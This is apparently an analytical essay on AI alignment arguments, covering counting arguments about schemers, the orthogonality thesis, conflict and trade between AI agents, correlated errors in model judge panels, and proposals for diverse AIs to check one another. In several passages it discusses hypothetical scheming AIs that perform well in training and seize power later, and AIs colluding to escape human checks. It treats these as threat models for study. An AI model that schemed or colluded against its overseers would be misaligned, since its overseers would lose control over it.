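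The networks could have learned functions that fit the training data but failed on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks had nearly perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new examples, while an ordinarily trained network got 98.5% of new examples right. The weights of the bad networks were often close to those of ordinarily trained ones. Training clearly doesn't sample at random from all the functions that fit the data.

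Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally probable if we know no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives the right answer when applied to the six faces of a die, but when applied to all the orientations in which a die might come to rest, it wrongly predicts that dice will often balance on a corner or an edge. They also reject the hazy argument, and put the probability that schemers will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

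In an online reply, Carlsmith defended the hazy argument with an analogy. Bob has gone to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it seems reasonable to give substantial weight to the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the town had ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but we learn little from that about his taste in food.

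By the same reasoning, the fact that networks do not overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers, and it is not obvious that it does. A schemer can pursue the same goal throughout, collecting coins in training and seizing power later. If networks avoid overfitting because training favours simple solutions, that preference might even help schemers, whose goals could be very simple. Carlsmith is right that the parallel argument leaves this open, but the hazy argument becomes much less important once there is direct evidence of what training favours.

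Other critics replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs. Suppose a network stores a 100-bit program. A general rule for addition takes up 20 bits and the other 80 have no effect, so 2⁸⁰ different programs follow the rule. Memorising the training problems takes 70 bits and the other 30 determine the answers to new problems, so 2³⁰ programs, about a billion, memorise, and each computes a different function. The memorising functions therefore outnumber the general rule by about a billion to one, but the programs that follow the rule outnumber those that memorise by 2⁵⁰ to one. Counting programs leads to the correct prediction that networks will learn to add, but it doesn't establish whether more programs would be schemers or non-schemers.

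### Bertrand's paradox

Mathematicians have long known that choosing "at random" can mean different things. In Bertrand's paradox, someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one chooses it:

| What one picks at random | When the chord is longer than the side | Probability |
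|---|---|---|
| Both ends of the chord | The second end falls on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| A point on a radius, with the chord crossing the radius there at right angles | The point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, from anywhere inside the circle | The midpoint is in a central disc with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

In a 2026 online exchange, a critic of counting arguments compared choosing a random goal to choosing a random chord of a circle. The critic argued that we have no correct way to say how common a kind of goal is unless we know what process produces an AI's goals.

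A defender replied that human-friendly goals would be rare under almost any natural measure. For example, one could write goals as strings of bits and make shorter strings more likely, or give an enormous network random weights and consider only the resulting networks that are superintelligent. Either method would make friendly goals common only if one built in a lot of specific information about what is good for people.

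If every reasonable measure gave friendly goals a share between one in a trillion and one in a thousand, we could call them rare without choosing a measure. This is the best case for counting arguments, and it answers Bertrand's paradox as far as rarity is concerned. The choice of method matters in the paradox because the three probabilities for the chord (1/4, 1/3 and 1/2) lie on both sides of any threshold between 1/4 and 1/2. It is plausible that friendly goals are rare on every reasonable measure if "friendly" means sharing human values in detail. It is less clear if any goal that leaves people unharmed counts as friendly, since a machine whose only goal was to make 100 paperclips might then qualify.

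The critic answered that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet natural selection has produced many intelligent animals with legs. A feature that is rare among possible designs can therefore be common among the results of a particular process. Both participants accepted that counting gives some evidence but that the details of training matter more.

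Training on human data supplies specific information about people, but it might not be enough to make a friendly goal likely. Suppose a million goals are equally likely, only one is friendly, and 1,000, including the friendly one, would lead to perfect performance in training. Perfect performance then raises the probability of the friendly goal from one in a million to one in 1,000. More training of the same kind would not help if all 1,000 goals led to the same behaviour. The friendly goal becomes likely only if the training method favours it over the other 999 for another reason. Carlsmith suggests one possible reason is that schemers have to do extra reasoning about how to gain power, which may harm their performance. We can't work out the size of this effect by counting goals.

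Another way to avoid depending on one measure is to look for results that hold under many. Tarsney defines a randomly generated utility function as one drawn from any distribution that meets three conditions:

- swapping utilities between outcomes does not change the probability of an assignment;
- every region of possible utility functions has some probability;
- the probability of caring equally about all outcomes is zero.

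Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first keeps open everything the second does and more.

Results of this kind still depend on how outcomes are listed. Suppose there are three outcomes: a world full of paperclips, a world full of staples and a world where people flourish. If ties have zero probability, Tarsney's first condition implies that each outcome has a 1/3 probability of being the agent's favourite. If we divide the paperclip world into 98 versions, one for each colour of paperclip, there are 100 outcomes, and the probability that the agent likes human flourishing best falls to 1/100.

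Tarsney's definition represents ignorance about one agent's final goals, but doesn't specify how two agents' goals are related. If one random draw gave two agents the same utility function, each agent's goals would be random by this definition, but the two agents' goals would always match. A measure over possible goals can help us infer how probable those goals are for one agent, but inferring how two agents' goals are related requires a further premise.

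### The argument from origins

Bostrom's discussion of human minds suggests a way to support that premise. He describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical in design. An intelligent alien would probably have evolved too, so we might expect it to care about things like food, injury or its offspring, but an AI need not care about any of them.

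Saying that an AI's goals "need not" be related to ours only claims that they could be unrelated. To conclude that they will be unrelated, we would have to add that evolution is the only important source of human-like goals and that AI has no connection with it. But evolution shaped human goals, and people with those goals wrote the books and web pages that developers use to train language models. If this text influences a model's goals, human evolution does too, even though the model did not evolve.

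*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models absorb human values in this way. A model predicting how to continue "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce a condemnation, because that is what people usually write. If asked to design a highly productive paperclip factory, it will not propose human flesh as a raw material, even if that were technically possible, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes this a plausible next step.

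Human-like text is weaker evidence about a model's terminal goals. People also write about fraud, murder and revenge, so a good predictor of text must be able to continue a villain's speech as well as a moral essay. Carlsmith notes that schemers and non-schemers alike would need detailed concepts of honesty and human values. A model's understanding of these concepts is therefore little evidence of whether it is a schemer. Training on human text is plainly a common cause of different models' knowledge of human values, but it is less certain that it gives them the same terminal goals.

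Designers may also make AI human-like on purpose. Armstrong points out that human minds are our only real model of general intelligence, and that human goals are the easiest for us to understand and so to try to build in. Bostrom, however, argued that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is also a claim about what is likely, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply it. It may have been true of programs whose goals someone had to write out in full, but it is less convincing for models that learn from human text before anyone gives them a task.

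However, an AI could have alien goals despite learning from people. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares support this claim with an analogy to evolution. In its usual form, the analogy is that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who want other things and use contraception. The critics object that the book gives no theory that data could test. Whatever its merits, the evolution argument doesn't depend on separate origins, because it claims that training can produce goals other than those it rewards.

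### Taking similarity to refute a possibility

The opposite mistake is to treat the goals of present models as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. The thesis requires only that some possible agent combines high intelligence with a given goal. Heylighen concludes that it "does not apply" to language models because they learn values and knowledge together. This may describe those models well, but it doesn't show that such an agent is impossible. Similarly, if every car in a town were white, we could reasonably predict the colour of the next one, but we could not conclude that red cars are impossible.

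The orthogonality thesis is compatible with even a perfect correlation between capability and preferences, so it is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models had more similar preferences. That finding is some evidence that capability and preferences are statistically related among those models. Armstrong argues against claims that no superintelligence we could build could have certain goals, so his arguments also allow for strong correlations among the AIs that people do build.

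Heylighen separately argues that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not exist. Any agent in a complicated world faces far more courses of action than it can examine. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, about 4 × 10⁸⁸, and a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. People and language models cope because their values and experience direct their attention to what is relevant. Heylighen argues that an agent with one rigid goal and no such guidance would face an impossible search.

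This would count against the thesis if it were right, but it seems to show only that no agent can examine every option. An agent can want as many paperclips as possible and settle for the best plan it finds. Chess programs play extremely well without examining every sequence of moves. They evaluate positions partly by which pieces remain, and these evaluations guide the search without being terminal goals. A paperclip agent might use what it had learned from human text to find plausible plans, then choose the one it expected to produce the most paperclips. Heylighen expects that forcing a model to maximise a single quantity would make it less flexible and less creative. This might make such agents rarer or less capable, but showing that none could be highly intelligent would take a further argument.

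The similarity of present models is relevant to step 3. If ten models trained on human text all turned out to have human-like terminal goals, we would have some reason to expect the same of an eleventh built in the same way. The evidence would be weaker than that from ten independent cases, since the models would have learned from much of the same text. It would be weaker still as evidence about an AI deliberately trained to have the terminal goal of making paperclips.

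## How arguments about conflict between agents change the sense of independence

Some people argue that AI agents will fight because their goals are independent. Others infer from the same premise that the agents will have nothing to fight about, or will keep one another in check. All of these conclusions are about what agents do, so they need premises about resources, bargaining and the ability to act together, as well as about goals.

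### Opposed goals and conflict

Two goals are opposed if whatever fulfils one better fulfils the other worse. Agents with different goals are in conflict if their actions leave them worse off than they would be under some outcome they could all have preferred.

Suppose the paperclip agent and the staple agent share 100 units of steel, and each wants to make as many of its products as possible. Their goals oppose each other over how to divide the steel. If they take 50 units each, there is no conflict, because neither could do better without the other doing worse. But if each uses 15 units to build fences against the other and has 35 left, they are in conflict, because both would prefer to have 50 each.

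Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define conflict in much the same way. They classify failures among AI agents by what the agents want and whether we want them to cooperate:

| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | The agents' actions do not fit together, so they miss a goal they share |
| Conflict | Different, but not completely opposed | The agents fail to cooperate, and some other outcome would have been better for them |
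| Collusion | Usually different | The agents cooperate when we want them to compete |

Under this definition, agents with completely opposed goals cannot be in conflict, because every gain for one is an equal loss for the other, and so no outcome is worse for both of them than some other outcome. A chess game, for example, cannot end in conflict, however hard the players compete.

Agents can also fail badly when their goals are not opposed. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on different driving conventions. One learned to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, as in the United States, and the other learned to move left, as in India. A third model described road scenes to them, and each chose what to do. These specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

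Both specialised models were meant to let the emergency vehicle through, and either convention would have worked if both had followed it. Someone who saw only the blocked road might have wrongly concluded that the models had different goals. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate.

### Do independent goals lead to conflict?

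Two AIs with unrelated terminal goals may still want the same resources, such as energy and steel. Since one can't have what the other uses up, one argument concludes that each will try to limit what the other can do. This argument usually assumes that the goals are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one agent's goals doesn't help predict the other's. The conclusion also requires that the goals be opposed over the outcomes the agents can reach, and that the agents fail to find a settlement both prefer to fighting.

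Edouard Harris investigated part of this argument in a series of posts in 2022. Two simulated agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI, moved around a grid of three cells by three. Each could be in any of the nine cells, even the same one as the other agent, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. A reward function for each agent gave every joint state a random number between 0 and 1. The procedure had four steps:

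1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Train the human agent to collect as much reward as it can while the AI moves at random, as if nobody had built the AI yet.
3. Freeze the human agent's policy, and train the AI to collect as much of its own reward as it can.
4. Repeat this with many pairs of reward functions, and average how well each agent does from each starting state.

Harris calls the resulting average POWER, a measure of how useful a state is to an agent whatever its goal turns out to be:

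POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the starting state, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward from that state onward, with later rewards counting for less according to the discount factor *γ*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only future rewards, and the multiplier turns their total into a weighted average per step.

If the two agents always had the same reward function, they had the same POWER in every state. The human agent then did better when the AI was in the central cell, where it had the most options, because the AI used those options for their shared goal. If the reward functions were independent, the human agent did worse when the AI was in that cell.

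| How the two agents' rewards are related | Correlation of rewards | Correlation of POWER across states |
|---|---|---|
| Always identical | 1 | 1 |
| Identical in a fifth of pairs, independent in the rest | 0.2 | About 0 |
| Always independent | 0 | About −0.5 |

Harris calls agents' reward functions "logically independent" when they have zero mutual information. Zero mutual information means that learning one agent's reward function reveals nothing about the other's, which is statistical independence across a population of possible pairs. It does not determine whether a particular pair of agents can both get what they want, and often they cannot. Two random reward functions give their highest score to the same joint state in only one of 81 draws on average. In the other 80, the agents cannot both be in their favourite state at once.

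The negative correlation therefore depends on more than independent goals. In these experiments, each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so the AI can take the human agent out of a state the human agent likes just by moving. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, their goals would be just as independent, but neither agent's movements would affect the other's reward. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, and the correlation across the 81 states would be exactly zero.

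Other features of the experiment limit what we can infer from it. The AI knows the human agent's complete policy. The human agent learns that policy without knowing that the AI will exist, and can never revise it afterward. This setup might represent a person facing a vastly superior AI, but not two AIs of similar ability. The agents' goals are also random numbers attached to states, unlike the goals of real agents.

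The threshold of 0.2 depends on the mix of cases. Harris gave a fifth of the pairs identical rewards and the rest unrelated ones. A population in which every pair agreed slightly might have the same reward correlation but a different correlation of POWER. A correlation across outcomes can also be positive even if the agents sharply disagree about the outcome that one of them would choose.

The last post in the series used a maze of 31 cells, with 961 joint states and independent rewards. The correlation between the two agents' POWER was again negative. Harris then barred the agents from occupying the same cell, which left 930 states and let each agent block the other. For agents that cared mostly about the near future, this made the correlation less negative. Both had fewer options when they were next to each other, so both benefited from staying apart.

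The same rule made the correlation more negative for more far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as Harris increased the weight on future rewards. The relation between the goals was the same in all these experiments, so the differences came from the maze, the rule and the agents' planning horizons. Harris regards the results as existence proofs, based on a small selection from hundreds of experiments.

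### Why agents might fail to settle

When two agents' POWER is negatively correlated, positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. They won't necessarily fight, since they may agree on a division instead. Hammond and colleagues describe several reasons why they might fail to agree, including uncertainty about each other's strength.

Suppose the staple agent must offer the paperclip agent a share of their 100 units of steel, and the paperclip agent will fight if it would get more from a fight than from the offer. There is a 3/4 chance that the paperclip agent is weak and would get 20 units from a fight, and a 1/4 chance that it is strong and would get 40. The staple agent would get 30 from a fight in either case, and the fight would destroy the rest.

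The paperclip agent would always accept an offer of 40, which would leave the staple agent with 60. If the staple agent offers only 20, it keeps 80 three-quarters of the time and gets 30 the other quarter, when the two agents fight. That averages 67.5, so an agent that wants as much steel as possible makes the lower offer. When they do fight, both agents would have preferred to take 50 each.

Neither agent makes a mistake here, so greater intelligence would not necessarily help. The paperclip agent could say it is strong, but it would have a reason to say so even if it were weak. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents may have better ways to solve this problem than people do, since one program might be able to let another inspect its code or verify some private fact about it. Two agents could therefore fight or settle without any change in their goals, depending on what they can prove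 to each other.

Agents' dispositions also affect how much they cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of AI agents repeatedly played a game where selfish choices hurt the group. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had succeeded. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and then declined, and those based on Gemini often fell below 60%. These were older models, and newer ones may behave differently. All the populations played the same game, so the relation between the players' assigned goals cannot explain why some populations cooperated more than others.

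### Do independent goals leave nothing to fight over?

A more reassuring argument starts from logical independence. Making paperclips does not exclude making staples, so an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples seem to have no conflict. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants paperclips would have no conflict with people, who mostly want other things.

The premise may be true, but the conclusion follows only if both goals can be achieved together, which is impossible for two maximisers that share a limited stock of steel. Neither needs to be hostile to the other. The paperclip agent might take steel that people need for bridges simply because it can make paperclips from it.

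Agents may overuse a shared resource even when restraint would leave enough for everyone. In simulations called GovSim, which Hammond and colleagues also describe, language models shared a fishing lake, a common pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Scarcity alone doesn't make goals completely opposed. In an online debate about AI cooperation, one participant argued that two AIs that want to remake the universe in different ways are in a zero-sum contest, where one can gain only what the other loses. Another replied that both AIs would rather toss a coin for the universe than both be destroyed. In a zero-sum contest, they would be indifferent between the two. If an AI's utility is 1 when it gets the universe, −1 when its rival does and 0 when neither does, a coin toss has an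 expected utility of 0, the same as mutual destruction. But an AI that cares only about its own project gets 0 whenever it doesn't get the universe, so its expected utility is 1/2 from the coin toss and 0 from mutual destruction.

The first participant answered that mutual destruction was very unlikely, and that one AI would eventually become strong enough to remove the other while losing little itself. This part of the disagreement is about which outcomes are possible and how likely they are. If one AI or the other must get everything, the correlation between their utilities is −1. If there is also an outcome in which neither gets anything, and all three outcomes are equally likely, the correlation is −0.5.

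The best case for expecting peace comes from trade. Suppose two agents each hold 50 units of steel and 50 of copper. One values only steel and the other only copper. If the first swaps its copper for the second's steel, each doubles its holding of the metal it values. They don't need to like each other, share an origin or care about each other's goals. The swap works because their goals differ. If both valued only steel, neither would have anything to offer the other.

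The agents would also gain nothing by stealing instead of trading, because an agent that values only steel has all of it after the swap and would not benefit from seizing the copper too.

Agents that value some of the same things have less to gain from trade and more to gain from theft. Suppose the first agent values a unit of steel at 2 and a unit of copper at 1, and the second does the reverse. The swap raises each agent's utility from 150 to 200, an increase of a third, instead of doubling it. If one agent seized everything, it would have 300. An agent that expected to lose everything if the attempt failed would prefer trade only if its chance of success were below two-thirds.

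The same means are useful for many different terminal goals, so agents with unrelated goals may be more like this second pair than the first. How much they can gain from trade depends on how differently they value the resources they hold, and whether they trade depends partly on how easily either could take everything by force. Neither fact follows from the logical independence of their terminal goals.

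### Separately built AIs as checks on one another

Around the time he helped found OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman gave an early version of the argument that many AIs will keep one another in check. According to Elektor Magazine, he expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He compared them to people, most of whom are good and can together contain the few who are not.

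The word "occasional" is important. If every AI has a small chance of being bad, and these chances are independent, bad AIs will be a minority in any large population. But if the same cause can make many AIs bad at once, bad AIs might be a majority.

Suppose five systems each have a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. If the flaws are independent, the probability that all five systems have one is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If one cause determines whether all five are flawed, such as an error in data that every developer used, the probability is 0.1. Having five different developers rules out a shared maker as a common cause, but not shared data. The argument's premise establishes only this limited causal independence, while its conclusion requires statistical independence between the flaws.

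Independence has a cost as well:

| | Independent flaws | One cause decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| All five systems have the flaw | 0.001% | 10% |
| At least one system has it | 41% | 10% |

Independent flaws are far safer than shared ones if the sound systems can stop a flawed one. But if a single flawed system could do irreparable harm before the others reacted, it would be better for one cause to make all five sound or all five flawed. The argument therefore also needs the premise that sound systems will be able and willing to intervene. An AI whose goals differ from the flawed one's may still have no reason to protect people.

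### How many independent systems a group is worth

Real groups of systems probably lie between these extremes. The formula for counting related cases, which came up with Galton's problem, gives an effective number for such groups, and it follows from the variance of an average. Suppose we average measurements from *n* systems, each with variance *σ*², and every pair has a correlation of *r*. The variance of the total is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

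(*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²) / *n*² = (*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent measurements has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. The two variances are equal if

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 systems count as 100/20.8, or about 5, independent systems. Adding more barely raises this effective number, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 here.

The correlation is easy to mismeasure. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to a model's repeated judgments of whether responses are correct. An accurate model consistently accepts correct responses and rejects incorrect ones, and pooling the two groups makes this consistency look like correlation. The paper therefore calculates the correlation separately for each group. In the pooled data, two models that reason by default seemed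 to have much more strongly correlated judgments than the others, but this difference disappeared when the groups were separated.

A hundred systems with an effective number of 5 can also be much more likely to fail together than five independent systems. Pairwise correlations are enough to calculate the variance of an average, but not the probability that every system fails. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of having a flaw, and there is a 20% chance that one cause decides whether all 100 have it or none do. Otherwise, each system gets it independently. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.2, but the probability that all 100 have the flaw is about 0.02, which is 2,000 times the probability for five independent systems. In another arrangement with the same pairwise correlations, no more than 29 of the 100 would ever have the flaw at once.

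### Shared errors in present models

Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, mainly because many developers now use panels of models to judge other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Each of the 1,000 pairs was labelled by 100 people, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

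The majority vote of the panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Like any claim about excess agreement, this comparison depends on the null model. Kohli allowed for difficulty by grouping items by how much the human labellers disagreed. This explained only 6.8% of the shortfall with three levels of difficulty and 13.5% with ten. Using human disagreement avoids estimating difficulty from the models' own answers, but an item that is easy for people may still be hard for models in general.

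Using models from different families reduces the correlation between their errors but leaves much of it in place. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges for labelling products in online shops. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. If the correlation had been 0.34 for every pair, the panel would still have been equivalent to only 2.7.

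Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed every individual judge, so a panel with an effective number of between two and three can still be useful. A majority vote can do worse than its best member if much less accurate members get an equal vote, but members of similar accuracy can correct some of one another's mistakes if their errors partly differ.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Three different companies built these models, but the paper suggests that the models may share errors because of overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures.

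However, part of that correlation would exist even between unrelated forecasters. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have errors of −0.5 when it lands heads and 0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither person is mistaken about the coin.

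There is also some evidence that better models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This was more common among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. If the trend continues, models good enough to check one another may be especially likely to share blind spots. The paper notes an alternative explanation, that some wrong answers are closer to being right and accurate models are therefore more likely to choose them.

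All these studies concern models' answers, not their goals. A correlation of 0.39 between errors about sentences shows that models from separate makers don't necessarily fail independently, but it does not show how strongly dangerous flaws in their goals are correlated.

### The case for deliberate diversity

The argument for checks is stronger if someone chooses systems for their differences instead of relying on different companies having built them. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested panels drawn from 32 models. On three sets of language questions, the full panel was equivalent to only about 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges when measured by whether each answer was right or wrong, and to between 4.2 and 6.5 when measured by how varied the panel's departures from human opinion were.

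They also examined every possible panel of five or seven models on these three sets and a set of online comments. In all eight cases, some panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate models. Replacing at most two members of that panel raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and its effective size, by the measure of variety, by 25% to 56%. The models removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. Weaker models that made different mistakes from the other members helped the panel more than strong models that made the same ones.

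Eric Drexler extends this idea to much more capable AI in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Altman assumes that most AIs are good, but Drexler allows for the possibility that none can be trusted. In his scheme, some AI systems would compete to propose plans, others would look for problems in those plans, and people would choose which plan to use. Specialised systems would then carry it out in steps while others monitored the results. A misleading proposal would have to get past several critics, any one of which might expose it.

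One participant in an online discussion of Drexler's work added that partly flawed AIs could correct one another's values. Suppose one AI wants to preserve people but remove their pleasures, and another wants to preserve people and intensify their pleasures. A natural compromise would be to preserve people and leave their pleasures alone. This works only if the errors differ, because two AIs that both wanted to remove people's pleasures would agree to do so.

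### AIs with a shared origin

Other people expect AIs with a shared origin to act together against humans. One online commentator on GPT-4 thought that if a later GPT model took over the world, it would probably do so as a coalition of millions of copies. Drexler sees a wider tradition of treating intelligent machines as a single side, and illustrates it with Alan Turing's remark, from around 1951, that we should expect machines to take control. Turing's remark does not mention a common origin or explain why the machines would cooperate.

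If AIs have the same weights or training, their goals are causally dependent. To conclude that they will act together against people, we also need to know that doing so would serve their actual goals and that they would be able to do it.

Copies can have opposed goals. The two sides do when a chess program plays itself, and two copies of a model might if one negotiated the price of a house for the buyer and the other for the seller. Even when copies have identical goals, those goals can be good. If a model cares about people, its copies have a reason to act together on people's behalf.

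A shared origin can still make cooperation easier without making goals identical. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AIs derived from the same model may find it easier to reason about one another. They also discuss agents that treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. In a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate. With one common kind of payoff, the results are:

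| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 4 |
| You defect | You get 4, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get 1 more by defecting. But suppose you are playing against a copy of yourself that will make the same choice as you with probability *q*. Given that you cooperate, you can expect 3*q*. Given that you defect, you can expect *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff if *q* is more than 2/3.

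Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Some argue that only the effects of a choice should count, and your choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, since both result from the same program. Evidential decision theory, which Hammond and colleagues mention, holds that an agent should consider what its choice is evidence of. Whether or not it is sound, the reasoning requires the players' choices to be correlated, but not their goals. Each player here cares only about its own score. Even a strong correlation doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two copies that reject the evidential argument will both defect.

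AIs can also collude without a shared origin. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. The study suggests that the programs learned to keep prices high at customers' expense. Two competing stations want each other's customers, but both gain if neither cuts prices.

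A critic of Drexler made a similar argument about far more intelligent systems. If 20 AIs can all get a better outcome by cooperating than by working against one another, people should not expect to be able to prevent them from cooperating. The AIs' goals need not be similar, as long as they are not exact opposites. This argument is stronger than the one from shared origin because it would apply equally to AIs from 20 unconnected companies.

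But gains from cooperation don't by themselves determine who will cooperate with whom. Another participant pointed out that an AI might gain just as much by joining with people against the other AIs. The critic thought this unlikely because such AIs could predict one another well enough to rely on an agreement, whereas people could not predict the AIs. The argument therefore depends on the difference in ability between people and AIs as well as on the AIs' goals.

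Drexler replies that whether AIs collude depends on their circumstances, which designers can influence. Collusion is easier among a few similar agents that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and know that the others are in the same position. It is harder among many agents with different histories and opposed tasks, especially if they have limited contact and make one-off decisions. Drexler argues that developers already have practical reasons to build the second kind of system, since diverse proposals and independent critics improve answers.

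Adding agents does not always help. Another commenter noted that authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small because a rebel can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup in a large one. Drexler's proposal avoids this problem only if collusion requires nearly everyone to join. If ten colluding systems could cause a disaster, expanding a group from 20 to 200 gives a would-be colluder more potential partners.

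Drexler's argument supports the claim that people could arrange advanced AIs to make collusion difficult. Predicting that AIs will not collude also assumes that developers will arrange them this way. Critics in the same discussion doubted this assumption because many language models learn from much of the same text, and developers deploy them on the internet, where it is hard to limit communication between them.
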